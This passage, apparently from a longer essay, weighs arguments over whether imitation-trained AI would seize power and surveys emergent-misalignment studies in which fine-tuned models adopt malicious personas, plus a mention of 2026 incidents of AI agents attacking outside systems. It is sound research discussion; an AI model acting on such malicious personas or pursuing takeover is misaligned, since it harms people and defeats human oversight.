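When a copy of Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, Matthew Barnett agreed with their conclusion but found their opening argument weak. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. History is therefore weak evidence about whether people would do it if they could, he argued, and "we have zero data" on how someone would behave after suddenly acquiring that much power.

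This has the same structure as the ten-step coin game. People who would seize total power if they could and people who never would can behave identically in every recorded situation, so the records don't determine which kind of person an imitator trained on them is copying. The problem isn't quite as bad as in the coin game, because how people use smaller amounts of power is some evidence of what they would do with more, but this evidence is not entirely reassuring. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would want ten trillion dollars without the broad consent of others, assuming they could get it and spend it.

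Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that people care less about additional wealth the more they have, and that they usually gain power gradually. He argued that a good imitator would share both tendencies, and that there would probably be many imitators, so no single one could easily take control of the others. Barnett largely accepted this. He also expects imitators to be safe, but his reason is that they will not be very powerful, and he thinks it unwise to rely on that in the long run.

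Barnett's objection applies even if the imitation is accurate. An accurate copy of a person is no more able to take over the world than that person is, but developers could run thousands of copies, make them much faster than people or combine them with other software. The resulting system might face choices that no demonstrator had, and its behaviour would then depend on how the imitator extended human motives beyond the demonstrations.

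In the same discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people want human extinction, or at least the deaths of much of humanity, so an accurate imitation of them would be dangerous. Grilo replied that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, and that calling for human extinction is very different from being willing to cause it. Krueger's concern, unlike Miller's, would arise even if every demonstrator were harmless.

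### Unintended behaviour after imitation training

These arguments are mostly about systems that do not exist yet, but some experiments have looked at unintended behaviour in existing models after imitation training. The best-known example is emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how earlier researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, with the writer of the insecure code as the demonstrator.

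The result supports part of Krueger's reasoning. The model seems to have learned a more general explanation of its demonstrator's behavior and applied it elsewhere, although the fine-tuning data could have taught it only to write bad code. Wang and colleagues found the same effect after fine-tuning on several other datasets, and in models without safety training. They also found it after reinforcement learning, so the effect is not specific to imitation.

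The researchers compared the models' internal features before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed. Several of the features that changed represent what they call misaligned personas. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. These results suggest that the general explanation the models had learned was a type of character. Pretraining text contains many malicious characters, so a model can already imitate how they talk, and fine-tuning may only have to make one of them more likely.

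*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to their likely sources. In four open-weight models, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the personas people use to get around safety rules. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening single features could make aligned models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. The researchers could also almost restore misaligned models' original behaviour.

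The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did, even in other models. One plausible explanation is that villainous responses to instructions teach a model that the assistant itself is a villain, which stories about villains do not.

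During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters and keep them distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages this ability, in addition to making a bad character more prominent. To test this, the researchers asked models to play various characters and answer questionnaires before and after fine-tuning, and compared them with models fine-tuned on harmless data. If this account is right, some of the misaligned behaviour comes from the model getting worse at imitation rather than from skilled pursuit of a goal.

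Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument, taken from a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, that an imitator might come to treat its own recent outputs as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI and then continue the story by taking over the world. They thought this was unlikely unless someone deliberately set up the story. Emergent misalignment makes that part of their reply less convincing, because fine-tuning on insecure code can bring out a malicious character without any mention of a story. But they also point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitator that continues the story as a human author would is unlikely to produce a plan that works.

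None of these three accounts of emergent misalignment involves a learned planner. A model can give a malicious answer by predicting what a malicious character would say, without comparing possible futures or working towards anything beyond the end of the answer. The character might have goals, though, and a model that imitated it well might plan to achieve them. To show that planning contributes to the misalignment, researchers would have to find that the model uses look-ahead like Haiku's to produce malicious answers, and that changing the goal changes the plan. Algorithm Distillation may have given an imitator an optimization procedure, but that imitator sought the same rewards as the agents it had copied.

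Experience with commercial AI agents can't easily fill this gap. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive policy. They warn that the results can be very bad if the reward differs, even rarely, from what the designers want. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems don't settle the question about imitation, because reward training alone could have produced that behaviour.
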